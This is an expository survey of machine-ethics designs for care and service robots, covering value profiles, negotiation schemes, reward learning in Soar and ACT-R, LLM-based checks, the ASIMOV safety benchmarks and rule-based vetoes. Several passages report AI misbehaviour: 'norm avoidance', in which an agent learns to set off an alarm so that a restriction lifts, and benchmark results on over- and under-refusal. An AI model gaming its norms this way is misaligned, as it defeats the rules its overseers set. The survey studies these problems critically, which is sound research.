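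Random selection makes the robot behave inconsistently when people disagree. Suppose 30% of respondents would deceive and 70% would tell the truth. The robot will then deceive 30% of the time, even if no respondent favors that rate. Over ten rounds of feedback, it has about a 97% chance of deceiving the person at least once. If it followed the majority instead, it would always be honest but would ignore the minority completely.

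Excluding experts' uncertainty can also distort the scores. Chen and colleagues left "uncertain" answers out of their analysis of the survey, although these made up 22% of answers about pills and 38% of answers about the game. If three experts say yes to deception, three say no and four are unsure, leaving out the unsure experts raises support from 30% to 50%. A robot using that figure would deceive half the time, even though the most common answer was "uncertain".

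Two features are also too few for this task. A mix-up between two vitamins and a double dose of a blood thinner could both be recorded as one mistake by a calm person. Chen and colleagues say that designers can add features, but each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of situations the survey has to cover. When they described the architecture, they were still building it and had not yet tested it with people.

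### A care robot that learns its user's values

In *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn (2019) objects to relying on ethicists at all, arguing that reasonable people hold different moral views and that it is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics. She also finds the Andersons' three medical principles too coarse, since they don't separate physical health from mental wellbeing or mention dignity or privacy. The Andersons' system learns its rules from cases, but it then applies the same rules to every patient.

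Misselhorn proposes a software module that would learn what its own user cares about. Building it would take four steps:

1. Researchers interview people who receive care and list the values that matter to them.
2. They write everyday scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, should the robot intervene when someone hasn't moved for a while, or constantly report her medical data to a hospital?
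3. Programmers turn the scenarios into a form the robot can process.
4. The user chooses among options in the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of which values she holds and how she ranks them. It keeps adjusting the profile as she comments on its decisions.

A user who values independence and isn't afraid of falling would then get fewer interruptions than one who worries about lying unnoticed after a fall.

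People's stated wishes can be a poor guide to what they deserve, though. Some old people feel useless and don't believe they have a right to good care, and a robot that simply followed their wishes would neglect them. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Misselhorn would look for them in group discussions at the first step. She would also start from Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, the things a person must be able to do and be to live well. These measures protect the list of values better than the individual profile, which the user later fills in alone at home.

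Learning from a user's daily reactions could make this worse. If a tired user dismisses every reminder, the robot may treat her as someone who values her independence and remind her less when she needs it more.

Misselhorn limits the module to people who live at home and can still make basic decisions about their lives. She excludes care homes. She also excludes self-driving cars, because a car's choices affect many people besides its owner. Even at home, a robot that follows the resident's views on privacy may film a visiting nurse who doesn't share them. No one had built the module when she published the plan.

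### Two users and one robot

A robot in a shopping centre has many users, so it can't simply follow one user's values. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the robot negotiate with itself on its users' behalf. Each user fills in a profile in an app, ranking from 1 to 5 how much priority the robot should give to people in various conditions.

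In one example, a robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

| Give priority to people | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| who are elderly | 2 | 4 |
| who are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| in urgent need | 3 | 3 |
| with a health condition | 5 | 3 |
| with anxiety in crowds | 3 | 1 |

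The robot makes offers for each user in turn, starting with the one who interrupts. An offer discloses one more of that user's conditions each time. The robot then judges the offer by the other user's ranks:

U = (sum of ranks for the conditions disclosed so far) − (sum of ranks for all the judging user's own conditions)

If *U* is greater than 0, the judging user gives way. Otherwise, the robot makes a counter-offer for that user if the user has more to disclose. If not, the negotiation ends and a default rule applies, such as first come, first served.

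Bob's offer reveals that he is elderly. In Alice's profile, his age scores 2, while her child and her urgency score 4 + 3 = 7, so she doesn't give way. The robot then reveals on Alice's behalf that she has a small child. In Bob's profile, this scores 5 and his own age scores 4, so he gives way and the robot goes on to the bathroom.

If the robot disclosed Alice's urgency first, it would count only 3 against 4 in Bob's profile. Bob has nothing left to disclose, so the negotiation would end there. With first come, first served as the default, the order makes no difference to who gets the robot when Bob interrupts, but it does when Alice interrupts:

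| Who interrupts | Child disclosed first | Urgency disclosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bob agrees, and Alice keeps the robot | No agreement, and Alice keeps the robot |
| Alice | Bob agrees, and Alice gets the robot | No agreement, and Bob keeps the robot |

Alice loses in the last case even though her two conditions have a combined score of 8 in Bob's profile, twice the score for his age. The negotiation stops before the robot can disclose that she has a child.

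*RobEthiChor* (2025), an earlier system for two robots, avoids this. Each robot starts with the conditions its own user ranks highest, which for Alice would be the child. It also keeps receiving offers after it has run out of its own, so Bob's robot would receive the information about the child in either order. When Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2026) tested *RobEthiChor* on real robots, pairs reached agreement in more than 73% of scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average. In the rest, the designers' default rule determined the result, and the users' profiles had no effect.

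### Tests and incentives

Reichert and colleagues tested self-negotiation in simulation with ten invented users. For each of the 45 possible pairs, they worked out by hand who should get the robot, with each member of the pair interrupting in turn. The program matched their answers in all 90 cases, and the same person in each pair won regardless of who interrupted. A first-come rule would have favoured a different person when the roles were swapped, so it apparently never decided a case. The order problem therefore seems not to have arisen, perhaps because of the profiles the researchers chose.

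Decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, fast enough for a conversation in a corridor. Most of that time went to loading the second user's data. No real users took part, and the researchers derived the correct answers from the same profiles that the program used, so the test shows that the program follows its rules but not whether Bob would accept the result.

Real users would also have a reason to exaggerate, since anyone could gain priority by claiming to be in a hurry. The robot could check some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but Reichert and colleagues mostly assume that people cooperate. A user who keeps an illness private loses the priority it would have brought.

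Users can also bias the ranks in a subtler way, because they know their own conditions when they fill in a profile. Reichert and colleagues argue that a profile isn't selfish, because the robot applies its ranks to everyone. But an elderly man who gives age a 5 and everything else a 1 would seldom have to give way, and he could sincerely believe that age deserves the higher rank.

Designers still influence the result by choosing the list of conditions. Bob might think that the person who has waited longest should go first, but the example profile has no entry for waiting time. Reichert and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that ethicists and groups of users help draw up the list.

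### What a rank can tell a robot

Alice's ranks show that she puts health conditions above small children and small children above urgency, but not by how much. A scale that gives only the order is called ordinal, and any new set of numbers that keeps the order carries the same information. On a cardinal scale, such as temperature, the distances between the numbers also have meaning.

The result of adding up ordinal ranks can depend on which numbers label the ranks. Suppose one person is in urgent need and anxious in crowds, and another has a health condition. The table compares them using Alice's published ranks and a second set of numbers in the same order.

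| Condition | Published rank | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly, disabled | 2 | 1 |
| Urgent need, crowd anxiety | 3 | 2 |
| Small child | 4 | 3 |
| Health condition | 5 | 5 |
| **Urgent need plus crowd anxiety** | **6** | **4** |
| **Health condition alone** | **5** | **5** |

The person with two conditions goes first under the published ranks, but the person with the health condition goes first under the new labels, even though Alice's order of priorities hasn't changed. Reichert and colleagues define a profile as an ordering and then add up its ranks, so their robot relies on information that the ordering doesn't contain.

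Even if the ranks were equally spaced, the scale would also need a true zero when one person has more conditions than the other. Zero would have to mean that a condition gives a person no claim to priority. Subtracting 2 from every published rank, for example, keeps the distances the same but changes the outcome, because the two conditions then total 1 + 1 = 2 and lose to 3.

The decision about Alice and Bob doesn't have this problem. Bob gives way because he ranks a small child above old age, and any labels in that order would give the same result. Alice refuses because she ranks her child above his age, and her urgency can only add to her reason for refusing. A robot could check whether different labels in the same order would change a decision, and ask for help if they would.

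Pontier and Hoorn's weights have the same weakness. Their order comes from medical ethics, with autonomy first, then avoiding harm, then doing good. If Pontier and Hoorn had set the weight for doing good at 0.49 instead of 0.52, the order would be the same, but their program would no longer try to persuade the patient with the facial growth. The Andersons' method should be less sensitive to the choice of numbers, because anyone who relabelled the degrees could derive the principle again from the same verdicts, and the thresholds would change to fit the new labels.

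To learn more than the order in which Alice ranks the conditions, a robot has to ask her about combinations, such as whether someone who is both in a hurry and anxious should go ahead of someone who is ill. Six conditions can combine in 63 ways, which nobody would want to compare in full, but a few such questions would show whether adding her ranks gives results she agrees with.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

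Even with a proper cardinal scale for each user, the robot could not determine whether Alice's 5 means as much as Bob's 5. Self-negotiation does not need this comparison, because it judges each offer entirely by one user's ranks. If Bob doubled every number in his profile, his comparison would change from 5 against 4 to 10 against 8, and he would still give way. The drawback is that two people's profiles may not lead to any agreement.

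Utilitarian evaluation adds one person's gain to another's loss, so it needs scores that are comparable between people. Suppose a care-home robot asks two residents how much they want help, from 0 to 10, and goes to the one who gives the higher number. Alice says 9 and Bob says 6. Alice may need help more, or she may just use higher numbers. Residents would also soon learn to say 10 so that the robot comes to them first.

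Designers can rescale the answers so that each person's lowest past answer becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. If Bob's answers have ranged from 1 to 6 and Alice's from 0 to 10, his 6 becomes 1 and her 9 becomes 0.9, so the robot now goes to Bob. This gives everyone the same range of influence, however large the numbers they use. However, Bob may have had an easy month in which the thing he wanted most was a newspaper, while Alice's 10 was for a fall. The robot would then fetch the newspaper while Alice waited with something nearly as bad as the fall.

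A care home could instead have a nurse rate every resident's need on one scale. The robot could then compare residents directly, but it would be acting on the nurse's view of their needs, which may differ from the residents' own.

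## Scores learned from reward or supplied by language models

No nurse or designer can rate every drink, reminder and detour in advance. A robot can fill some of the gaps by adjusting its scores after seeing the results of its actions. It can also query a language model, whose training text covers far more situations than a team could write rules for.

### How Soar learns a score

Soar can learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after it acts and changes its scores so as to collect more reward. The scores are the numeric preferences that Soar uses when vetoes and rankings leave a choice open. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total score of operator *a* in situation *s*. It serves as a prediction of the reward that the operator will bring, now and later. After the agent applies *a*, collects reward *r* and selects its next operator *a′* in the new situation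 *s′*, Soar changes the old score by:

δ = α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracketed term is the prediction error, or the reward the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the score, and γ discounts later rewards, as in Cloos's formula. The Soar manual gives defaults of 0.3 for α and 0.9 for γ. If several rules contributed to the score, Soar divides the change equally among them.

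Suppose "bring the cola" has a score of 5, "bring the sugar-free cola" has a score of 6, and the robot tries the ordinary cola twice. After each delivery it selects "return to the charger", which has a score of 2. One designer gives a reward of 10 when the user thanks the robot. The first update is 0.3 × (10 + 0.9 × 2 − 5) = 2.04, which raises the cola's score to 7.04. The second is 0.3 × (10 + 1.8 − 7.04) = 1.43, which raises it to 8.47. Another designer also gives 10 for the thanks but subtracts 12 for the sugar, so the reward is −2.

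| Reward | Score at the start | After one delivery | After two | Where the score settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks only | 5 | 7.04 | 8.47 | 11.8 |
| Thanks minus sugar | 5 | 3.44 | 2.35 | −0.2 |

The first robot prefers the ordinary cola after a single delivery, and the second learns to avoid it, although both use the same learning rule on the same user. The robots can learn how often she says thank you, but not whether her thanks should outweigh her blood sugar. Someone still has to decide that by choosing the penalty of 12, which has the same function as the harm weight in the cake example.

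The timing of a reward also affects what the robot learns. The user thanks the robot at once, but a high blood sugar reading may arrive an hour later. Soar credits a reward to the last operator the agent executed, and earlier operators receive a share that shrinks with every decision in between. After 100 decisions, a penalty of 12 shrinks to about 0.0003. The second designer avoids this by subtracting points for the sugar when the robot serves the drink, but this requires the designer to predict the harm in advance. Soar also collects the same reward every cycle until a rule removes it, so the user's thanks count several times if the programmer forgets to clear them.

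ACT-R treats delay differently. When a reward *R* arrives, ACT-R updates the rules that have fired since the previous reward:

U_new = U_old + α · (R − t − U_old)

Here *U* is a rule's utility, *t* is the number of seconds between the rule's firing and the reward, and α is 0.2 by default. The equation has no term for the value of the next action. A penalty of 12 that arrives an hour late becomes −3,612, so the harm still lowers the rule's utility. But a bonus of 10 with the same delay becomes −3,590, so the robot would learn to avoid late benefits almost as strongly as late harms. A designer has to scale the rewards to suit the delays or deliver them sooner.

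In either architecture, a robot that learns only from experience has to cause a harm before it can learn to avoid it. This may be tolerable when the harm is a lukewarm cup of tea, but not when it is an overdose, so the robot needs a veto on overdoses from the start.

### Adding reasons and norms to reward

A reward can also settle a moral conflict without anyone noticing. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and will drown unless the robot rescues them. Someone standing on the bridge may block its way, and the robot could push that person in. Suppose a designer sets the reward at −10 for pushing someone in and +4 for each rescue. The robot will then push one person off the bridge to save three, but not to save two.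 The designer never wrote this rule, and it becomes apparent only when the rewards are added up.

Dargasz uses reward only for delivering the package and handles morality in a separate module. The module contains rules that link facts to obligations. For example, if someone is in the water, the robot must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. When the robot can't meet both obligations, it follows the one ranked higher. To enforce a prohibition, the module can remove the forbidden actions from the robot's options. To carry out a rescue, it hands control to a neural network trained for that task.

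The robot learns its rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the robot. If the robot walks past a drowning person, the judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds that as a rule. The judge can correct how the robot ranks its rules in the same way.

Dargasz tested the design in simulated bridge worlds, including a larger one and some with chance events, and compared it with an agent that learned from moral and practical rewards together. The reason-based agent learned its obligations from feedback and acted on them. However, the judge was a small program with fixed rules, so the tests did not include the changes of mind and disagreements that would occur among human judges.

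One drawback of the fixed ranking is that it ignores how likely an action is to cause harm. If rescue ranks first, the robot will rush across the bridge whether the chance of pushing someone in is 1% or 99%. An agent trained on reward would take the difference into account. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities, and suggests using expected outcomes to help rank reasons in future versions.

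Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, presents a design for handling several judges who disagree. Reward again trains the agent to do its task, while software advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors determine whether a norm applies by setting arguments against one another. For example, a norm might forbid a taxi to stop on the road. The argument "a child is crossing" would defeat the norm, and "the child has reached the pavement" would defeat that argument and restore the norm. The advisors report any violation to the learning agent, which compares actions first by their compliance with norms and then by reward.

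Alcaraz tested the agents in four simulated taxi worlds and tracked their reward and violations during training. Because writing every argument by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also built an algorithm to extract arguments from data, and compared its accuracy with a standard classifier's on several datasets.

The thesis also identifies a problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to cancel a norm instead of obeying it. For example, a home robot might be allowed to enter the bedroom only when an alarm is sounding. If its charger is in there, it may learn to set off the alarm. Alcaraz tested remedies in scenarios that varied whether the agent or an outside event cancelled the norm, and whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying. In some scenarios, the agent also had a second goal that it could reach only by cancelling the norm. These seem the hardest to judge, because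 a robot with a legitimate reason to test the alarm behaves like one that sets it off to get into the bedroom.

### What a language model can supply

A robot learns from reward only about situations it has encountered. A language model can contribute to a choice the robot has never faced, and it can do so at several points in Soar's decision cycle.

| Use of the model | Possible output in the cola example | What the agent still has to check |
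|---|---|---|
| Propose options | "Offer sparkling water with lemon" | Whether there is any in the house |
| Supply facts | "Fruit juice also raises blood sugar" | Whether this matters for this user today |
| Judge acceptability | "Refusing without a reason would be rude" | Whether this user would agree |
| Write rules | "If the user has diabetes, prefer sugar-free drinks" | Whether the rule needs exceptions |

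Kirk, Wray and Laird (2023), in *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents*, explain why the checks matter. A model's knowledge comes largely from unvetted web pages, its answers change with the wording of the query, and it has no information about the robot's own kitchen unless the agent includes it in the query. Queries also take time and money. They favour having the agent itself query the model when it detects a gap in its knowledge, because it can then describe exactly what it needs to know.

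Their group had already combined GPT-3 with human instruction in a simulated office robot, which Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, built in Soar. A later experiment, reported by Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, measured how much checking helps. A simulated robot had to put away 35 objects in a kitchen, 15 groceries and 12 things in an office. For each object, the agent went through five steps:

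1. It prompted GPT-3 for several possible goals, such as "the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard is closed".
2. It simulated using each answer, to see whether it could parse the sentence, see the objects and grasp what it had to move.
3. When an answer failed, it sent back the reason, such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet", and collected new answers.
4. It had GPT-4 pick the most reasonable of the remaining goals.
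5. In some runs, it then asked the user to confirm the goal with a yes or no.

The baseline agent used prompts with examples but did none of this checking.

| Task | Completed by the baseline | Completed with checks | Words needed from the user for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 52.5% | 77.5% | 403 without checks, 127 with |
| Store groceries | 66.7% | 94.4% | 92 without checks, 44 with |
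| Organise the office | 35.7% | 92.9% | 184 without checks, 60 with |

The robot could not have used more than 70% of the raw answers about the kitchen. Newer models would presumably do better, but part of the problem was missing information. The agent couldn't tell clean mugs from dirty ones. When the researchers added a line saying that dishes on the table were dirty, task completion in the kitchen rose to 92.5%.

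These checks establish only whether the robot can carry out an answer, so they can pass one that it shouldn't carry out. "The bleach is in the fridge" would pass all of them, since the robot can parse the sentence, see both objects and lift the bottle. Kirk and colleagues warn that models can produce unsafe and unethical answers, and they rely on the user to catch such cases. A moral check would need its own knowledge, such as a rule to keep poisons away from food.

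A mistake at this point can last, because once the agent has learned a goal, it performs the task again without consulting the model or the user. *CogRec* (2025), a Soar program that recommends products and does not control a robot, queries a language model at an impasse and uses chunking to turn the answer into a permanent rule. If a care robot did the same, it would keep acting on a bad answer about medicine.

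A language model can also write the rules directly. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), one model turns a plain-language description into Soar rules, Soar runs them, and a second model uses the results to suggest corrections. Running a rule exposes broken syntax and actions that don't achieve their purpose, but not a missing exception, such as low blood sugar in a rule against sugary drinks, unless someone tests for it.

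### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge directly whether an instruction is acceptable. The model receives the instruction, a picture, a description of the situation and a "constitution", which is a list of rules in ordinary language. It then answers whether the instruction breaks the rules. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

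The team generated most of its rules from imagined accidents. They used a model to generate a dangerous addition to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator to draw it in. The model then generated instructions that would turn out well or badly in the new scene, and a rule to prevent the bad ones. The same process produced test questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital injury reports and science fiction. The test portion has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

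A model's verdicts matched people's 84.3% of the time with the best generated constitution, more often than with human-written constitutions or none. Automatic amendments, which made rules more general, raised another constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best verdicts still differed from people's on roughly one instruction in six, although the benchmark includes many hazards, such as chainsaws and unattended stoves, and is harder than a normal day in a care home.

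Sermanet and colleagues also found that long, detailed constitutions work better than short ones when the underlying model has been compromised. A short rule such as "do what is best for people" leaves nearly every decision to the model. But anyone who can edit the constitution can change the robot's values in plain English, without the programming skills of the hackers Vanderelst and Winfield worried about.

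The second version of the benchmark separates recognising a danger from knowing what to do about it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury and its severity, then work out how telling the grandmother would change the risk. Other parts of the test use 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with limits on what a robot can do, such as a maximum load. These were the results in September 2025, for models that newer ones have since replaced:

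| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from a written description | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

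A robot that calculates expected welfare depends on the second and third abilities. The models were weaker at these, but did better when they had more time to reason before answering.

Five people labelled each written scenario, and Jindal and colleagues discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. This gives every question a defensible answer but removes cases in which reasonable people differ. The filter would probably remove the case of Mr. K, who skips his medicine because it makes him sleepy. A high score therefore indicates that a model recognises hazards, but is little evidence of how it would weigh a person's health against their wishes.

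Other tests from that period measured whether robots refuse dangerous orders. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in one test from 2024 rejected only 5–10% of hazardous household instructions. In another test, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that refusal is the wrong response when the order is harmless and the danger appears later. A robot that notices a pan starting to smoke should turn off the heat, not just stop cooking.

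DeepMind's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers more of these responses. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in July along with new robot models. It tests a language model that plans a robot's task while a second model moves the limbs. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the planner has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, stop the robot when a person comes too close or hardware fails, hold back tasks the second model can't do reliably, and ask for human help when an instruction is unclear. Asking for help, which the 2017 food agent could not do, may be the most useful of the four for a care robot.

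Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and restarted it once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), bars customers from using the planner for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. This probably rules out using it in a robot that hands out heart medicine, but not in one that fetches snacks.

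*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour and doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A nursing home may forbid something that a family allows at home. Sermanet and colleagues similarly think constitutions should vary with local law and culture.

### Consistency, inspection and speed

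Hand-written scores with a greedy policy lead to the same choice whenever the facts are the same. Learned scores change with experience, so two identical robots will come to make different choices if one user says thank you and the other doesn't. Designers can prevent this by switching learning off after training, but the robot then stops adapting to its user.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. In ten repeated runs of the tidying experiment, completion rates varied by only about two percentage points, but the agent had filtered the model's answers first. On Princeton HAL, which tests AI agents on office-type tasks, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the basis of DeepMind's new planner, scores 0.78 out of 1 for consistency on airline customer service and 0.75 on general research questions. Neither test concerns moral judgement, but there is no obvious reason to expect moral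 verdicts to be more consistent. Even a model that gives its usual verdict on a drink 95% of the time has a 64% chance of giving at least one different verdict in 20 independent requests.

A learned score of 7.04 is as readable as a hand-written harm weight of 2, but the number doesn't show whether it came from thanks, health or a bug that counted the thanks twice. Soar lets programmers label each reward with its source, but the learning mechanism doesn't use the labels, so programmers have to keep a log if they want to trace a score. A resident's family can read a constitution more easily than either number, but they can't see how the language model applied it. The model can cite a rule and give a reason, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the verdict, and the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

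Soar can apply its rules and stored scores without querying an outside system, whether people wrote the scores or the agent learned them. A large language model often runs on a distant server, which adds delay and makes the model unavailable when the connection fails. Smaller models can run on the robot, but they generally scored lower in the 2025 ASIMOV tests. Hansen and Xu's planner addresses the delay by working out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. This helps with predictable tasks such as fetching a snack, but not with sudden events such as a resident starting to fall.

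Designers can avoid most of the delay by using the model in advance. It could draft rules for a hundred likely requests, a nurse could correct them, and Soar could then apply them instantly and consistently. But when a resident's diagnosis changes, someone has to find every stored rule that depended on the old one.

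## Norms, constraints and vetoes

Designers have to decide how strongly each rule should constrain a robot when the scores favor breaking it. A nurse who checks the rules will want some of them to hold whatever the scores are. For example, the robot should never give a double dose, however much a resident wants a second pill. But it should probably break a rule against entering the bathroom if a resident has collapsed in there.

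### Three ways to combine rules with scores

A filter removes every option that breaks a rule, and the robot picks the highest-scoring option left. Soar's "prohibit" preference works this way. With a strict order, the robot compares options on the most important duty first and uses the next duty only to break ties, as Bremner and colleagues' robot does. A penalty subtracts points for a violation, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the rule.

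The three methods can lead to different actions. In this invented example, a resident has told her robot to stay out of the bathroom, and she has now been in there longer than usual. The score covers her health and her embarrassment, and the penalty for disobeying her is 5.

| Option | Chance of missing an injury | Disobeys her | Score | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | 6% | No | 0 | 0 |
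| Call through the door | 3% | No | 4 | 4 |
| Open the door and look | 1% | Yes | 12 | 7 |
| Go in | 0% | Yes | 8 | 3 |

The robot calls through the door if it uses a filter. It goes in if it uses a strict ranking that puts safety first and obedience second. It opens the door and looks if it uses the penalty.

A penalty above 8 would give the same result as the filter here, but when every option breaks a rule, the filter leaves the robot with no permitted action, while the penalty still ranks the options. A strict order also always produces an answer, but a trivial difference can decide it. The robot would go in even if that cut the chance of missing an injury only from 0.01% to zero.

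Scheutz argues that some principles should hold even when a filter leaves no option, and cites the dictum that "rights trump utility". Killing a person, for example, should still not be among the options. A designer who accepts this needs to distinguish prohibitions the robot may relax when it has no permitted option from those it may never relax.

Some designs combine a filter with expected utility. Wilson's *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* describes a planned DIARC robot, SAM, that looks after Patty, who is distressed and doesn't want her medicine. SAM could cry or threaten to shut down, give her the medicine against her will, reason with her, or listen to her worries. A filter would block the emotional manipulation. SAM would then choose between reasoning and listening by expected utility, adjusted for empathy. Listening might not get the pill taken on time, but it could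 build trust that helps on later days.

Wilson's utility calculation also gives extra weight to anything the robot uses as a means to its goal. This follows the principle of double effect, under which harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The calculation had closely matched people's judgements about trolley problems, in which someone must decide whether to let one person die to save five. In those problems, every outcome is known in advance, whereas SAM would have to guess how Patty will feel tomorrow. Wilson was still integrating the model into the robot's software.

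### Rules as objections in LIDA

In LIDA, a moral rule has to compete for attention before it can affect a decision. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), explained how this would work. LIDA selects an action five to ten times a second, and most moral choices take only one of these cycles. An unfamiliar situation starts a longer deliberation, which follows the psychologist William James's account of how people make up their minds. Small programs play four parts in it:

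- Proposers bring a possible action to attention.
- Objectors bring up a reason against it.
- Supporters bring up a reason for it.
- A timekeeper starts a timer when a proposal appears. An objection stops and resets the timer, and support or a new proposal restarts it. If the timer runs out, the agent normally acts on the proposal.

Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who is tempted to copy the company's Photoshop onto a home computer. Memory links copying with stealing, so the proposal to copy the software brings up the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector uses the rule to stop the timer. A supporter replies that most of the work would be for the company, which restarts the timer.

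The argument does not go on forever, because every idea loses strength each time it wins attention and the timer runs for less time after each restart. A strong proposal can therefore outlast a weak objection, and a deadline can force a decision while objections remain. Strong rules outlast weak proposals until the agent thinks of something better.

A rule in LIDA therefore acts more like a penalty than a filter. This seems realistic for people, who sometimes talk themselves into breaking rules. It is less desirable in a robot that hands out medicine, where a reason such as "she really wants it" could override a rule if it were raised repeatedly.

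Repetition can make a rule stronger. If the agent applies the ban on stealing to software often enough, it may learn the narrower rule "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". That rule then suppresses a proposal to copy unlicensed software before deliberation begins. The agent can also learn exceptions, such as a license that allows one copy at work and one at home, but only after it has deliberated about such a case and decided to go ahead.

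Wallach and colleagues called the model morally neutral because an agent built on it could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else. The model also could not represent what other people believe or intend. The researchers presented it as a framework for experiments and had not built a moral agent with it.

### A care robot built from constraints

Madl and Franklin partly implemented CareBot, a care robot based on LIDA, in simulation and describe it in a chapter of Trappl's *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems* (2015). CareBot moves around a simple two-dimensional world with patients, a kitchen, medicine and a power outlet. It fetches things, recharges itself and alerts a caregiver if a patient shows no vital signs.

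In one scene, CareBot has just reached patient 2 with food when patient 3 calls out. The two events compete for the robot's attention, and the delivery would normally win because patient 2 is close by and handing over the food completes a goal. But if the call is a medical emergency, a special detector gives it much more weight, and CareBot goes to patient 3.

CareBot's designers decided beforehand that an emergency outweighs a meal, so the robot doesn't estimate how much either patient would gain. Few people would dispute that priority. The difficulty is building a detector that can distinguish a cry for help from a request for a newspaper.

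Madl and Franklin then suppose that patient 2 has diabetes and asks for a very sugary dessert. Their simplest solution is to link high-sugar food to a "concern" signal, which would make CareBot alert a human caregiver instead of serving the dessert. The robot would need this knowledge in advance, since nothing in its original rules connects sugar with harm.

One reason to prefer constraints to utilitarian calculation in LIDA is the amount of computation needed to compare total welfare. LIDA would have to simulate each action, estimate how everyone affected would feel and weigh the results. This work grows with the number of people, so designers would have to limit both how many people LIDA considers and how long it spends. Beyond those limits, the robot would fall back on its built-in reactions anyway.

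Constraints also let designers start without a complete moral theory. Madl and Franklin use an approach called adaptive incrementalism, which begins with a few behaviours whose consequences people understand well and adds or changes rules after testing. CareBot has physical limits as well as moral rules. It moves slowly and carries only light objects, which reduces the harm a bad decision can do.

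Madl and Franklin propose writing moral tests for each new function before writing the function itself. One test might simulate a person falling, with calling for help as an acceptable response. Suppose a programmer later adds a rule that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot recharges instead of calling for help, the test fails and the programmer knows the rule needs an exception. Madl and Franklin suggest drawing tests from legal cases and from UNESCO's collection of bioethics case studies.

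They also propose testing the robot while it works and switching it off if it fails a test. Switching it off is sensible if the robot has learned something dangerous, but it could be disastrous for a patient who has just fallen and has nobody else to call for help. A safer version would alert a person before shutting down.

### Reasons for refusing a command

DIARC's designers have paid more attention to what a robot tells people when a constraint applies. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, list reasons why a DIARC robot may turn down a command:

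- The action is forbidden.
- The plan would lead to a forbidden state.
- The robot doesn't know how to do the action.
- The surroundings don't meet some condition, such as an open path.

If a robot says only "I can't", the person doesn't know whether to clear the path, teach the robot or drop the request. The 2017 robot that refused to walk after seeing an X didn't help its user work out which of these to do.

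DIARC at first applied its prohibitions everywhere and checked only the immediate results of an action. Jackson, Li and colleagues, in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, added norms that depend on place and a planner that checks all the steps of a task in advance. If *C* is a context, *x* is an action or state, and *k* is a step in the plan, the planner translates norms as follows:

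- "In *C*, *x* is forbidden" becomes: for every *k*, ¬(*C_k* ∧ *x_k*)
- "In *C*, *x* is obligatory" becomes: for every *k*, ¬(*C_k* ∧ ¬*x_k*)

In words, no step may combine the context with a forbidden action or leave out an obligatory one.

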